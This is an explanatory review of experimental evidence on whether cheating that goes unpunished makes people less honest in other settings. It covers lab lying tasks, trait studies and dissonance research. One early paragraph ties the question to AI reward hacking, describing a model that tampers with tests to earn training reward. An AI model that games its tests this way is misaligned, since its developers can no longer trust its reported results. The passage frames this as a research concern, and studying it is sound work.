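# Human Evidence on Whether Rewarded Cheating Erodes General Honesty

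## What the question asks and how dishonesty is measured

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on cheating since the 1920s, and much of the work concerns whether rewarded cheating in one setting makes people less honest in others. Rewarded cheating means breaking the rules of a task and gaining by it, without detection or punishment. For example, suppose a student copies in an exam, goes unnoticed and gets the grade. Is she more likely to claim expenses for a taxi ride she never took when she has a job a few years later than she would have been if copying had been impossible?

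Discussions of this question often confuse three claims. Escalation is an increase in the size or frequency of dishonest acts when the same opportunity recurs, as when a student copies one answer this term and a whole page the next. Spillover is a causal effect of conduct in one setting on conduct in another, as when the student later pads an expense claim *because* she once copied and got away with it. The trait explanation is that the same people cheat in several settings because of a lasting disposition, so this student would have padded the claim even if she had never had the chance to copy.

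More than one of these can be true. She might also grow bolder in exams but stay scrupulous about money, which would be escalation without spillover. But spillover and a lasting trait both predict that people who cheat in exams will also cheat on expenses, so we can't tell them apart from a correlation between the two kinds of cheating, however strong. If spillover is real, a school that prevents copying also makes its students less likely to cheat a future employer, whereas if only the trait is real, the school just makes its grades fairer.

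The question now comes up for AI models as well. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a high score. Sometimes a model engages in reward hacking, which means it earns the score in a way the designers did not intend, such as tampering with a test instead of solving the task. The training then reinforces the tampering, much as the grade rewarded the copying. Developers want to know whether this also makes the model less honest in other situations, and researchers have begun to run experiments on it. The human evidence is an obvious place to look for a precedent, though a person who gets away with cheating and a model under training may have little in common.

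### The ideal experiment

*How to Measure Behavioral Spillovers* (Galizzi and Whitmarsh, 2019) describes the design needed to test for spillover, which it defines as the observable causal effect of a change in one behaviour on a different, later behaviour that shares some underlying motive with it. Its examples come mostly from health and environmental behaviour, but the same logic applies to cheating.

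For cheating, the experiment would randomly assign people to two groups. The first group takes a quiz, marks its own answers and collects money for each correct one, so people can earn more by cheating. The second group takes the same quiz, but the experimenter marks the answers. Later, ideally on another day, everyone faces a test of honesty with no visible link to the quiz, such as a cashier handing them too much change. The estimate of spillover is the share of the first group who keep the extra change minus the share of the second group who do.

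Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of habitually dishonest people into both groups, so that trait alone should not make the groups behave differently at the till. Suppose that 40% of the group given a chance to cheat on the quiz do so, and that 25% of the whole group later keep the change, compared with 20% of the other group. The chance to cheat has then raised later dishonesty by 5 percentage points. If the whole increase comes from the 40% who cheated, cheating made them 5 / 0.40 = 12.5 percentage points more likely to keep the money. This calculation assumes that people who declined the chance to cheat were unaffected by it, but resisting temptation may also change how people behave afterward. The difference between the groups could also be negative, if people who have cheated try to make up for it.

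It is tempting to compare the people who cheated on the quiz with everybody else. That comparison throws the randomisation away, because the cheaters selected themselves. (There is also a nuisance to deal with: people who could cheat leave with more money, and the experimenter may need to top up the other group so that wealth doesn't explain the result.)

Real studies usually fall short of this design in some way. Galizzi and Whitmarsh criticise the spillover literature in general for relying on self-reported behaviour, which correlates only weakly with actual behaviour. They also criticise studies that counted a change in attitudes or intentions as spillover. Few researchers checked later whether an effect had lasted. Studies of cheating have a further problem, because a rise in dishonesty may be only escalation or practice if the second test closely resembles the first.

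### Measuring something people hide

In most laboratory tasks for dishonesty, people can lie in private, and researchers estimate the lying from the group's results. In the die-roll task, people roll a die unobserved and receive more money for reporting some numbers than others. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) presented the design in *Lies in Disguise* and listed its advantages. It is easy to run, and the experimenter knows what honest reports would look like overall. Nobody can detect an individual lie, so participants have less reason to act out what they think the experimenter wants to see. Honest reports of a six-sided die average 3.5, so if a large group paid by the number reported averages 4.2, some of its members lied.

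The coin-flip task works the same way with two outcomes. Suppose 70% of a group report the winning side of a fair coin, when only about 50% should have seen it. If no winner reports a loss, the extra 20 points must come from the 50% who saw the losing side, so the estimated share of losers who lied is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 40%. About five of every seven people who claimed a win told the truth, but the experimenter can't tell which ones.

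The 40% is also less precise than it looks. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With 100 people in the example, the interval for the share of losers who lied runs from about 22% to 58%. With 1,000 people, it runs from about 34% to 46%.

Other tasks can identify individuals who overclaim, but they have drawbacks. In the matrix task, people search grids of twelve numbers, such as 4.56, for the pair that adds up to exactly 10.00, then count their own successes and pay themselves. Some experimenters compare these claims with the scores of a control group whose sheets they mark themselves. Others hide a code on the sheets that links each person's real score to the claimed one. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) point out in *The Truth About Lies* that an inflated claim need not be a lie, because people miscount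 or believe they have found a pair when they haven't. People may also inflate their scores to look competent rather than to earn more money. And participants who suspect a hidden code may behave more honestly than they otherwise would.

The sender–receiver game has two players. The sender knows which of two options pays the other player more, and sends a message recommending one of them. The receiver then chooses without seeing the payoffs. The experimenter sees every lie, and the lie usually costs another participant money, whereas in the other tasks the money typically comes from a research budget. But the sender has to guess how the receiver will react. Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia note that some senders may tell the truth because they expect the receiver not to follow the message, and the game still counts this as honesty.

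Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly ask people or consult records. *Moving beyond self-reports to estimate the prevalence of commercial contract cheating*, by Curtis, McNeill and colleagues, reports that surveys suggest around 2% of Australian students engage in commercial contract cheating, meaning they pay a business for work that they hand in as their own. Their own survey used a scoring method that encouraged truthful answers by rewarding those that proved more common than respondents predicted. From this survey, they estimated that 11.4% had obtained pre-written work from commercial file-sharing sites. Times Higher Education, in *Self-confessed cheats 'the tip of the iceberg'*, reported that about two and a half times as many students admitted academic dishonesty when they had an incentive to tell the truth.

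Self-reports undercount cheating, and they can also mislead studies of whether cheating spills over from one setting to another. Some people are more candid than others, so those who admit to copying at school are also more likely to admit to padding expenses at work. The two answers can therefore correlate even if the two kinds of cheating are unrelated.

Official records avoid that problem but miss most dishonest conduct. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) studied former clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, whose collapse brought those clients extra scrutiny and exposed frauds that might have stayed hidden. Their evidence suggests that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They estimate that 10% of large listed firms commit securities fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). Records also fit the present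 question poorly because people with an expulsion or a conviction on file were eventually punished for their cheating.

### How much people cheat when they can

Two large meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) estimate how much people lie in experiments. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experimental studies of 44,390 people in 47 countries and concluded that people lie surprisingly little. In every study, participants reported the result of a die roll, coin flip or similar private draw. The paper put these reports on a scale where 0 is the average payoff from honest reporting and 1 is the highest payoff on offer. If people cared only about money, everyone would score 1. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of the possible gain from lying.

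Larger stakes barely changed this figure, even across a 500-fold range up to 50 dollars. Abeler and colleagues found lower claims in experiments where people reported many times than in one-off experiments. This is a first piece of evidence against automatic escalation, but it is weak because the two kinds of experiment may differ in other ways.

People who could have claimed a six often lied only partially and claimed a five. In new experiments with more than 1,600 participants, Abeler and colleagues found less over-reporting when a computer made the draw and the experimenter could later check it. They conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest. If that is right, someone may cheat in one setting and behave well in another because the second exposes her more, without any change in her character.

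Gerlach and colleagues covered all four tasks, with 44,050 choices. They separated the share of people who lied from the amount of lying, and the two measures give rather different pictures:

| Task | Estimated share who lied | Amount of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver | 51% | 51% of messages were false |
| Die-roll | 52% | 30% of the possible over-claim |
| Matrix | 48% | 17% of unsolved grids claimed as solved |
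| Coin-flip | 30% | 31% of losers claimed a win |

About as many people lied in die-roll tasks as in matrix tasks, but the die-roll liars took much more. The die-roll figure of 52% is an upper bound because it is based on people who rolled the lowest number, who had the strongest reason to lie. It compares the share of people who reported that number with the one in six who should have rolled it.

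Laboratory rates may not describe ordinary life. After adjusting for task type and other features, Gerlach and colleagues found that the share of liars was 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in the laboratory. Students supplied 63% of the observations. *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the probability of lying as about 47% for a 20-year-old and 35% for a 60-year-old. The lower rate at 60 is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that small dishonesties accumulate over a lifetime, but the comparison is between people born decades apart and can't show how any individual changed.

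Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2023) argued in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the averages in the meta-analysis mostly reflect which experiments researchers happened to run. One project, which offered people a Lindt chocolate for reporting the right side of a coin, entered the meta-analysis 48 times because it ran three variants in each of 16 countries. On average, 18% of its participants lied, and counting the project once would raise the coin-flip rate from 30% to 35%. Another estimate, that 100% of a group had lied, was based on the absence of a report that only about four people should have made. The meta-analysts corrected some errors and replied that the gap between tasks remained, with 30% lying in coin-flip tasks and 50% in die-roll tasks. Both sides agreed that controlled experiments, rather than comparisons of averages, should establish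 what causes the gap. The safest reading is that many people lie when they can do so safely and many others don't, in proportions that depend heavily on the set-up.

Publication bias may also skew the published record. Positive results are more likely to appear in journals than null results, which inflates averages. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of this bias in almost all their measures, and Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, put the expected replication rate for 99 of the articles in their set at only 38%. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they collect data, so that readers can notice if they later go looking for a favourable result.

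Even an honest, preregistered test of spillover needs many participants. Researchers usually express a result as an effect size (d or g), the difference between two groups in units of the standard deviation, and call about 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In the pooled die-roll data, the average claim was 4.24, while honest reports would average 3.5. Divided by the standard deviation of a fair die, that difference is an effect size of about 0.43. This effect comes from direct temptation, and one that has to carry over from one setting to another is likely to be smaller. Suppose rewarded cheating raised the share of liars in a later coin-flip task from 30% to 40%. Reported wins would rise only from 65% to 70%, because half the participants would win without lying. A study would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level.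 If researchers could see each lie, they would need about 350 in each group.

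## 1928 onwards: is honesty one general trait?

The trait explanation assumes that people are fairly consistent in how honest they are from one setting to the next. Hartshorne and May (1928) tested this assumption in *Studies in Deceit*. They gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren, mostly between 8 and 16 years old, a series of chances to cheat, lie and steal in the classroom, at home, at parties and in athletic contests.

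The researchers could usually detect cheating that the children thought nobody would find out about. To measure copying, they collected the children's test papers, secretly recorded the answers, and then handed the papers back with an answer key for the children to mark their own work. Any changed answer showed that the child had cheated. To measure peeping, they asked children to mark small circles with their eyes shut, which hardly anyone can do well without looking. To measure stealing, they gave children a box of puzzles that included some coins and counted the coins when the box came back. To measure lying, they asked children whether they had cheated on the earlier tests.

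Hartshorne and May then used correlations to measure how well a child's conduct on one test predicted conduct on another. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The correlations between nearly identical tests were high. For example, copying from an answer key correlated at close to 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test some months later. Between different kinds of test, the average was only about 0.23, and many children who copied answers did not take the coins. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which is about 5% for a correlation of 0.23.

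The two researchers concluded that children learn separate habits for separate situations, rather than having a unified trait of honesty. If so, the trait explanation is weak, because it depends on such a trait.

### Burton's reanalysis and the arithmetic of averages

Roger Burton reanalyzed these correlations in *Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963). He kept the most reliable tests and looked for a single factor that would account for the correlations between them. The first factor accounted for roughly 35% to 43% of the variation in scores. Burton took this as evidence of a modest general tendency to resist temptation, though he agreed with Hartshorne and May that children do not divide into the honest and the dishonest. He also found that more similar tests correlated more strongly.

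The percentages are less impressive than they sound. If six tests were uncorrelated, the first factor would still account for a sixth of the variation, or 17%. If they all correlated at 0.23, it would account for (1 + 5 × 0.23) / 6 = 36%. A factor of about the size Burton found is therefore compatible with the low correlations that led Hartshorne and May to reject a general trait.

Single tests can correlate weakly even if there is a general trait. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part, which the child brings to every test, and a specific part, which applies only to that test and includes luck. A correlation of 0.23 between tests then means that the general part accounts for 23% of the variance in scores on one test and the specific part for 77%.

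If we average each child's scores over ten tests, the variance of the general part stays at 0.23 because that part is the same in every test. The specific parts are unrelated and largely cancel out, so their variance falls to 0.77 / 10 = 0.077. The general part now makes up 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.077) = 75% of the variance, and this average would correlate at 0.75 with the average over ten other tests. For *k* tests with an average correlation of *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives this correlation as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

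| Tests averaged | Correlation with the average of as many other tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |

People who believe in a general trait of honesty can cite the middle column, which shows that with enough tests we could rank children reliably by their average honesty. People who doubt it can cite the right-hand column, which never rises above 0.48 (the square root of 0.23) however many tests we add, so we would still predict any single act rather badly.

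The general part could also be something other than honesty, because it is whatever the tests share. Children who struggle at school, for example, have more to gain from copying in every classroom test. The general part may not be a fixed trait either. Each child faced a series of temptations, and one who copied successfully on the first test may have copied on the second because the first went well. That would be escalation, or spillover if the second test was of a different kind, and it would also raise the correlations. Burton's method can't separate these possibilities.

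### Honesty-Humility

Personality psychologists now usually measure honesty with a questionnaire. The HEXACO model has six broad dimensions, one of which, Honesty-Humility, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) tested how well Honesty-Humility predicts actual lying. They reanalysed 16 studies with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. Most of these people had privately tossed a coin or rolled a die and received money if they reported a winning result.

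Heck and colleagues corrected for lucky wins as in the earlier coin-flip example, but let the probability of lying vary with each person's Honesty-Humility score. Previous analyses had often ignored luck and so underestimated the link between Honesty-Humility and lying.

The odds of lying (the probability of lying divided by the probability of not lying) roughly halved with each standard deviation increase in Honesty-Humility (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.47 to 0.60). An estimated 38.1% of people one standard deviation below the average were prepared to lie, compared with 14.8% of people one standard deviation above it. The effect is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the questionnaire and willingness to lie. The other five HEXACO dimensions added little once Honesty-Humility was in the model.

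The link between questionnaire scores and lying in the task was no weaker in the half of the studies where at least two weeks passed between the two. The gap matters because the questionnaire asks about dishonesty, which could affect how people behave soon afterwards. One item asks whether respondents would steal a million dollars if they knew they could never get caught, and someone who has just said yes may feel free to lie about a coin toss. The questions on modesty and greed also predicted lying about as well as the ones on fairness, though each of these sub-scales had only two or three items.

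The questionnaire also shows how averaging weakly correlated items can produce a reliable score. Its ten items have a combined reliability of 0.74, which implies that single items correlate with each other at only about 0.22. A psychologist who looked at only two items could therefore conclude that Honesty-Humility does not exist. Hartshorne and May's single tests correlated with each other at almost exactly the same level.

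In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) measured paid dishonesty twice in 1,916 people, about five weeks apart. They still describe Honesty-Humility as a robust predictor, and say earlier findings for several other traits were inconsistent or inconclusive.

None of this shows where the trait comes from. Someone who has profited from cheating for ten years may well answer the questionnaire differently than she would have at the start. In that case, a low score would be partly a result of the cheating.

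### Laboratory cheats outside the laboratory

Questionnaires and coin tosses are both artificial, so several studies have compared people's cheating in a laboratory task with their conduct elsewhere.

In *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct*, Cohn and Maréchal (2018) gave ten coins each to 162 pupils aged 12 to 20 at two Swiss schools. The pupils tossed the coins behind partitions and could keep every coin that came up heads. They kept 62.8% of them, which implies that they misreported about a quarter of the tosses that came up tails. Their teachers separately rated how often each pupil disrupted lessons, missed homework and stayed away from school.

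Pupils who took all ten coins scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on misbehaviour than pupils who took five, after adjustment for age, sex, nationality, type of school, parents' education and cognitive ability. That compares pupils at the extreme with pupils in the middle; across the whole group, taking one standard deviation more coins (a little under two) was associated with about 0.2 standard deviations more misbehaviour. The true link between cheating and misbehaviour may be stronger, because the number of coins taken also depends on luck, and an honest pupil will sometimes toss eight heads. But missing homework breaks a rule without being dishonest, so the study may have picked up a general disregard for rules.

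Potters and Stoop (2016), in *Do cheaters in the lab also cheat in the field?*, came closer to measuring honesty in both settings. Participants first played a game in which they could cheat unobserved, and an unusually high payoff suggested that they had. The researchers then paid them by bank transfer, deliberately overpaid some of them, and emailed everyone to state the correct amount and ask whether the money had arrived. Cheating in the game correlated at 0.31 with keeping quiet about the overpayment.

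The correlation of 0.31 probably overstates the link in the whole group. Potters and Stoop overpaid 50 of their 102 participants by €5, choosing the 25 highest and 25 lowest scorers in the game. Leaving out the middle makes a correlation look stronger. If scores were roughly normally distributed, 0.31 among the extremes corresponds to about 0.23 among everyone. With only 50 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.31 is also wide, from about 0.03 to 0.54.

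In *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018) gave public transport passengers a die-roll task. Fare dodgers were more likely than ticket holders to report the most profitable result. The two kinds of dishonesty are fairly similar, since both involve a small gain at the expense of an organisation.

Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) studied students and government nurses in India. Nurses who cheated more in a dice task also turned up for work less often, according to Cohn and Maréchal's review of this evidence. Students who cheated more were more likely to want government jobs. A workforce may therefore be dishonest because of who applied, which complicates any comparison between workplaces.

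*Who cheats* (Keller and Kiss, 2024) treats the link between laboratory cheating and outside conduct as established, and extends it to deceptive market practices and tax evasion. But at least one experiment produced a clear null result. At the University of Essex between 2017 and 2019, 249 participants had five seconds to pick a colour in their heads from a list of 60. They then saw three short lists of colours and could claim £1, £3 or £5 if their colour was on one of them. None of the 60 colours appeared on the short lists, so every claim was a lie, and 59% of participants made one.

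A few days later, the same people stated their earnings on a form, and the experimenters paid them the amount they claimed. A hidden code on the form let the experimenters compare each claim with the person's real earnings. Of the 123 people who left the form in a locker, about 19% claimed too much, and those who had lied about the colours were no more likely to do so than the others (correlation 0.04). Among 103 people who had to hand the form to an experimenter, about 5% claimed too much, again with no significant link to lying about the colours.

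This result weakens the case for a general trait but doesn't refute it. Only about 23 people in the locker group overclaimed, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.22, so a modest link like the one between pupils' coin tosses and their misbehaviour is still possible. In a separate task in the same experiment, participants could lie about whether they had predicted a die roll. Results on that task had a weak correlation of 0.16 with overclaiming in the locker group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

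### Infidelity and misconduct at work

The laboratory studies involve small sums of money, but *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) examined more serious conduct. In 2015, hackers released the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people who wanted affairs. Griffin and colleagues matched the names and billing addresses of paying customers to records of professional misconduct. They compared police officers and financial advisers who had a record of misconduct with similar colleagues who did not. They also looked at people the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, had sued over alleged fraud or insider trading.

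| Group accused or found guilty of misconduct | Number | Had a paid account | Comparison group with a paid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers | 960 | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers | 1,319 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| SEC defendants, compared with financial advisers | 613 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| SEC defendants, compared with chief executives and finance chiefs | 569 | 4.0% | 1.8% |

The difference between SEC defendants and financial advisers is not significant at the usual 5% level, but it is larger and clearly significant when unpaid accounts are included. In the fourth setting, Griffin and colleagues examined large American companies. A company's chance of facing a securities class action or having to restate its accounts in a given year was 5.6 percentage points higher if its chief executive or finance chief was a paying customer. This roughly doubled the risk, since the average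 chance was also 5.6%. However, only 47 chief executives and 48 finance chiefs had paid accounts.

When the behaviour is rare, a doubled risk is compatible with a very weak correlation. Among the police officers, having a paid account correlated with misconduct at about 0.06, and screening for paid accounts would have missed 97% of the officers with misconduct. Many of those missed may have had affairs by other means, which would hide part of the link between infidelity and misconduct.

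Griffin and colleagues interpret their results as support for the classical view that honesty and integrity shape conduct across different areas of life. They considered whether corrupt firms attract unfaithful people, but accounts held by other senior executives did not predict company misconduct. They acknowledge that they can't rule out every form of selection. The shared trait could also be recklessness. Paying for an affair with a credit card in one's own name takes some indifference to being found out, and people like that may also be worse at hiding misconduct at work.

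### What a modest trait means for spillover

One dishonest act is a poor guide to another of a different kind, as Hartshorne and May said, but people do have some general tendency to be honest or dishonest, and if Hartshorne and May meant to deny this, they were wrong. Across very different methods, the correlations mostly fall between 0 and 0.3. Studies that compare cheating at school with cheating at work should therefore find a positive correlation even without any spillover, and nobody knows precisely how large a correlation this tendency alone would produce.

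Because the general trait is modest, spillover that works through it can also do only limited damage. Suppose rewarded cheating lowered the general part of a child's honesty by half a standard deviation, a substantial change in character. That part accounts for only 23% of the variance on a single test, so the child's score on any one later test would fall by 0.5 × √0.23 = 0.24 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 270 children per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the researchers averaged ten later tests for each child, the drop would be 0.43 standard deviations, and about 85 children per group would be enough. Most experiments on spillover would be more informative if they measured later honesty in several ways.

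Low correlations between honesty tests don't rule out a general decline in honesty. Correlations compare people with one another, so a change that affects everyone equally doesn't alter them. If a school stopped punishing copying and all its pupils became slightly more willing to lie, steal and cheat, the correlations could stay the same. Rewarded cheating could also spread to similar situations, such as from copying in arithmetic to copying in spelling, without affecting general honesty. Burton's finding that similar tests correlate more strongly makes this narrower spread more plausible than a general decline, though we would see the same pattern if children had separate habits for separate situations.

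## 1950s onwards: does cheating change what the cheater thinks of cheating?

If cheating on an exam makes someone more likely to cheat later on an expense claim, the most obvious explanation is a change in the cheater's own opinions. A student who copied and got the grade may decide that copying is not so bad, or that she is not an especially honest person. In the 1950s and 1960s, social psychologists developed two theories that predict this kind of change.

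### Dissonance and self-perception

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, proposed in 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when two things they know conflict, and that this discomfort pushes them to change one of the two. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger (1962) compared the discomfort to hunger but noted that it is usually harder to relieve. Under this theory, a student who disapproves of copying but has copied is likely to change her opinion, because she can't undo the copying.

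She could reduce the dissonance by deciding that copying is acceptable, which would make her more willing to copy again and perhaps to cheat in other ways. Or she could reduce it by deciding that she hardly copied at all, because she almost knew the answer anyway. She would then still disapprove of cheating as much as before and have no new reason to pad an expense claim, so only the first change is a plausible route to spillover.

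Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, explains attitude change without discomfort. Bem argued that people often infer their own attitudes as they would a stranger's, from behaviour and circumstances. A student who notices that she copied when nobody made her do it may conclude that she doesn't much mind copying. This seems most likely in people who have never thought much about honesty and so have no firm view of it. Dissonance should mostly affect people who care about honesty, because it requires a view firm enough to conflict with the act.

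### Mills's contest

Dissonance can also change how people who resist temptation view cheating. A child who stays honest gives up a prize she wanted, and she can justify the loss by deciding that cheating is worse than she had thought.

Mills (1958), in *Changes in moral attitudes following temptation*, asked sixth-grade children how they felt about cheating, then had them compete for prizes in a contest that was very hard to win honestly and in which cheating looked safe. When he asked again afterwards, the children who had cheated had become more lenient towards cheating, and those who had resisted had become harsher.

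The children sorted themselves into these two groups, which weakens the evidence that cheating changed their attitudes. Measuring attitudes beforehand helps, because a child who was always lenient should give lenient answers both times. But attitudes can also change for other reasons. Suppose a boy became more lenient between the first questionnaire and the contest because his friends boasted about cheating. He would then be more likely to cheat, and he would give more lenient answers afterwards, even if cheating had no effect on his attitude.

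Randomly assigning who gets a chance to cheat would solve this problem, but if Mills was right, it could also hide the effect. Suppose half the children cheat and become one point more lenient, while the other half resist and become one point harsher. The average attitude stays the same, even though cheating made half the children more tolerant of it. An experiment would have to give randomly chosen groups temptations of different strengths, so that more people cheat in some groups than in others. Even then, resisting a strong temptation may make people's attitudes toward cheating harsher than resisting a weak one does.

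*Dishonesty in the Classroom* describes a similar test in which a visiting scholar seemed to let slip the answer to a difficult quiz question. Many students used the answer to try to win a reward, even though the researchers had first tried to make them think about moral codes. The students who cheated condoned cheating more than a control group did. We would expect this difference even if cheating changed nobody's mind, because the control group includes many people who would have refused to cheat.

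Both studies measured opinions about cheating. Neither result tells us whether the cheaters went on to behave less honestly anywhere else.

### One dollar and twenty dollars

Dissonance theory predicts that the more people gain by an act, the less they will come to approve of it, which is the reverse of what common sense suggests. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) proposed that the amount of dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D is everything the person knows that conflicts with the act and C is everything that supports it. A reward counts towards C, so a larger reward means less dissonance.

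Suppose a student's disapproval of cheating has a weight of 6. If she cheats for a prize with a weight of 2, the ratio is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. If the prize has a weight of 18, the ratio is 6 / (6 + 18) = 0.25, and she has less need to revise her opinion of cheating because she can tell herself that she did it for the money. The insufficient-reward prediction is therefore that her opinion will change most when the reward is only just large enough to persuade her to cheat.

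Festinger and Carlsmith tested it on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour giving pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really an assistant, that the tasks had been enjoyable. An interviewer who did not know what anyone had received then asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

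| Group (20 students each) | Rating of the tasks | Wish to take part in a similar experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The students who lied for $1 rated the tasks significantly higher than the students who lied for $20. They had not put more effort into the lie, since judges who read transcripts of the conversations rated the $20 group as slightly more persuasive, if anything. Bem offered a different explanation, that the students judged their own opinions as an observer would. An observer will assume that someone who praises a task for $1 means it, but will discount the same praise from someone paid $20.

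The evidence is thin by modern standards. The reported statistics imply an effect size of about 0.7 for the difference between the two payments, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.3. On the second question in the table, the difference was not significant. Festinger and Carlsmith also excluded seven of the 27 students offered $1 and four of the 24 offered $20. Some of these students had refused to be hired or had told the assistant that the tasks were really boring. They may well have been the least likely to persuade themselves that they had enjoyed the tasks, so excluding them could have inflated the result.

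Other experiments at the time had similar results. Festinger describes a study in which Arthur Cohen paid students 50 cents, $1, $5 or $10 to write essays against their own opinions, and the students who were paid the least changed their opinions the most. According to *Attitudinal Consequences of Induced Discrepancies Between Cognitions and Behavior*, schoolchildren who argued for shorter summer vacations also changed their minds less when the reward was high.

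Threats should work like payments, since a severe threat gives a child a good reason to resist temptation. The textbook chapter *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* describes an experiment in which adults forbade children to play with an attractive toy. Children who received only a mild threat came to like the toy less, and still did several weeks later, while those who received a harsh threat liked it more than the mildly threatened children did. A school might therefore improve its pupils' attitudes more with a deterrent that is just strong enough than with a harsh one. But the children changed their attitude to a particular toy, which can't establish that they became more obedient in general.

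The same limitation applies to the dollar experiment. The students who lied for $1 changed their opinion of the tasks, but nobody asked what they thought of lying. A student who comes to believe that turning pegs was fun also believes he told the truth, so he can go on disapproving of lies. The experiment is therefore evidence for a kind of change that leaves general honesty intact.

Even if the insufficient-reward prediction is right, large rewards for cheating may do more damage overall because they tempt more people. Suppose 20% of a class cheat for a small prize, and each becomes 0.5 points more tolerant of cheating. For a large prize, 60% cheat, but each becomes only 0.2 points more tolerant. The class average rises by 0.10 points with the small prize and 0.12 with the large one, leaving out anyone who resists and becomes harsher on cheating. A large reward may also keep people cheating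 for the money even if their opinion of cheating never changes. Their cheating would then escalate, but only until the money stopped.

### What 39 laboratories found

Researchers later varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid. An instruction explains an act much as a payment does, so someone who cheats because a teacher told her to can attribute the cheating to the teacher. Greenwald and Ronis (1978) quote a review that called the role of personal responsibility the main discovery in the theory's first 20 years, and they argue that it changed the theory substantially. One of Festinger's own examples of dissonance, a person who stands in the rain and doesn't get wet, involved no personal responsibility.

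Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the effect of free choice in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed the responses of 3,822. In most laboratories, the students heard that their university was considering higher tuition fees, which nearly all of them opposed. Most students had given their opinion of the increase in a survey at least a week earlier. One group had to list arguments for the increase. A second group did the same after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider.

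| Group | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the survey | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for it, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for it on instruction | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

Free choice made no detectable difference. The effect size for support afterwards was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04), far below the averages of 0.51 and 0.81 in two earlier meta-analyses. The reminder did make students feel freer to refuse (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale), so the experiment did vary how free the choice felt.

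Arguing for the policy made students more favourable to it than writing about other policies did (effect size 0.26, 95% interval 0.18 to 0.34), but they still firmly opposed it. The students who wrote about other policies also became half a point more favourable to it, so a before-and-after change is weak evidence without a control group.

Dissonance may not have caused the effect that held. Students who argued for the policy felt more conflicted and uncomfortable, as Festinger would have expected. But among those free to refuse, the more conflicted students ended up less favourable to the policy. Vaidis and colleagues are cautious about this finding because they had not designed the study to examine emotions, and the students most opposed to higher fees may have felt worst about defending them. The effect may instead have occurred because spending a few minutes thinking of arguments for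 a policy makes it seem a little more reasonable. Students who copy an answer do not normally list arguments for copying, so even this small effect might not occur after cheating.

Critics of the replication pointed out that the instructed students still felt moderately free, so perhaps they experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that nine earlier studies had reported instructed participants feeling even freer, yet still claimed support for the theory. They also listed the sample sizes of about a hundred earlier experiments. Most had fewer than 25 people per group, and none was preregistered. With 20 people per group, an experiment would detect an effect of 0.26 only about one time in eight. When small studies of an effect that size nearly always report success, publication bias or flexible analysis is a likely reason.

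An older objection is that these experiments may not measure real changes of opinion. Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, argued that people feel awkward in front of others after defending a position they disagree with. They then try to excuse or justify themselves, and the amount they received affects how awkward the situation looks. If a cheater expresses more tolerance of cheating only to save face with an interviewer, we have little reason to expect that tolerance to affect what she does when nobody is watching.

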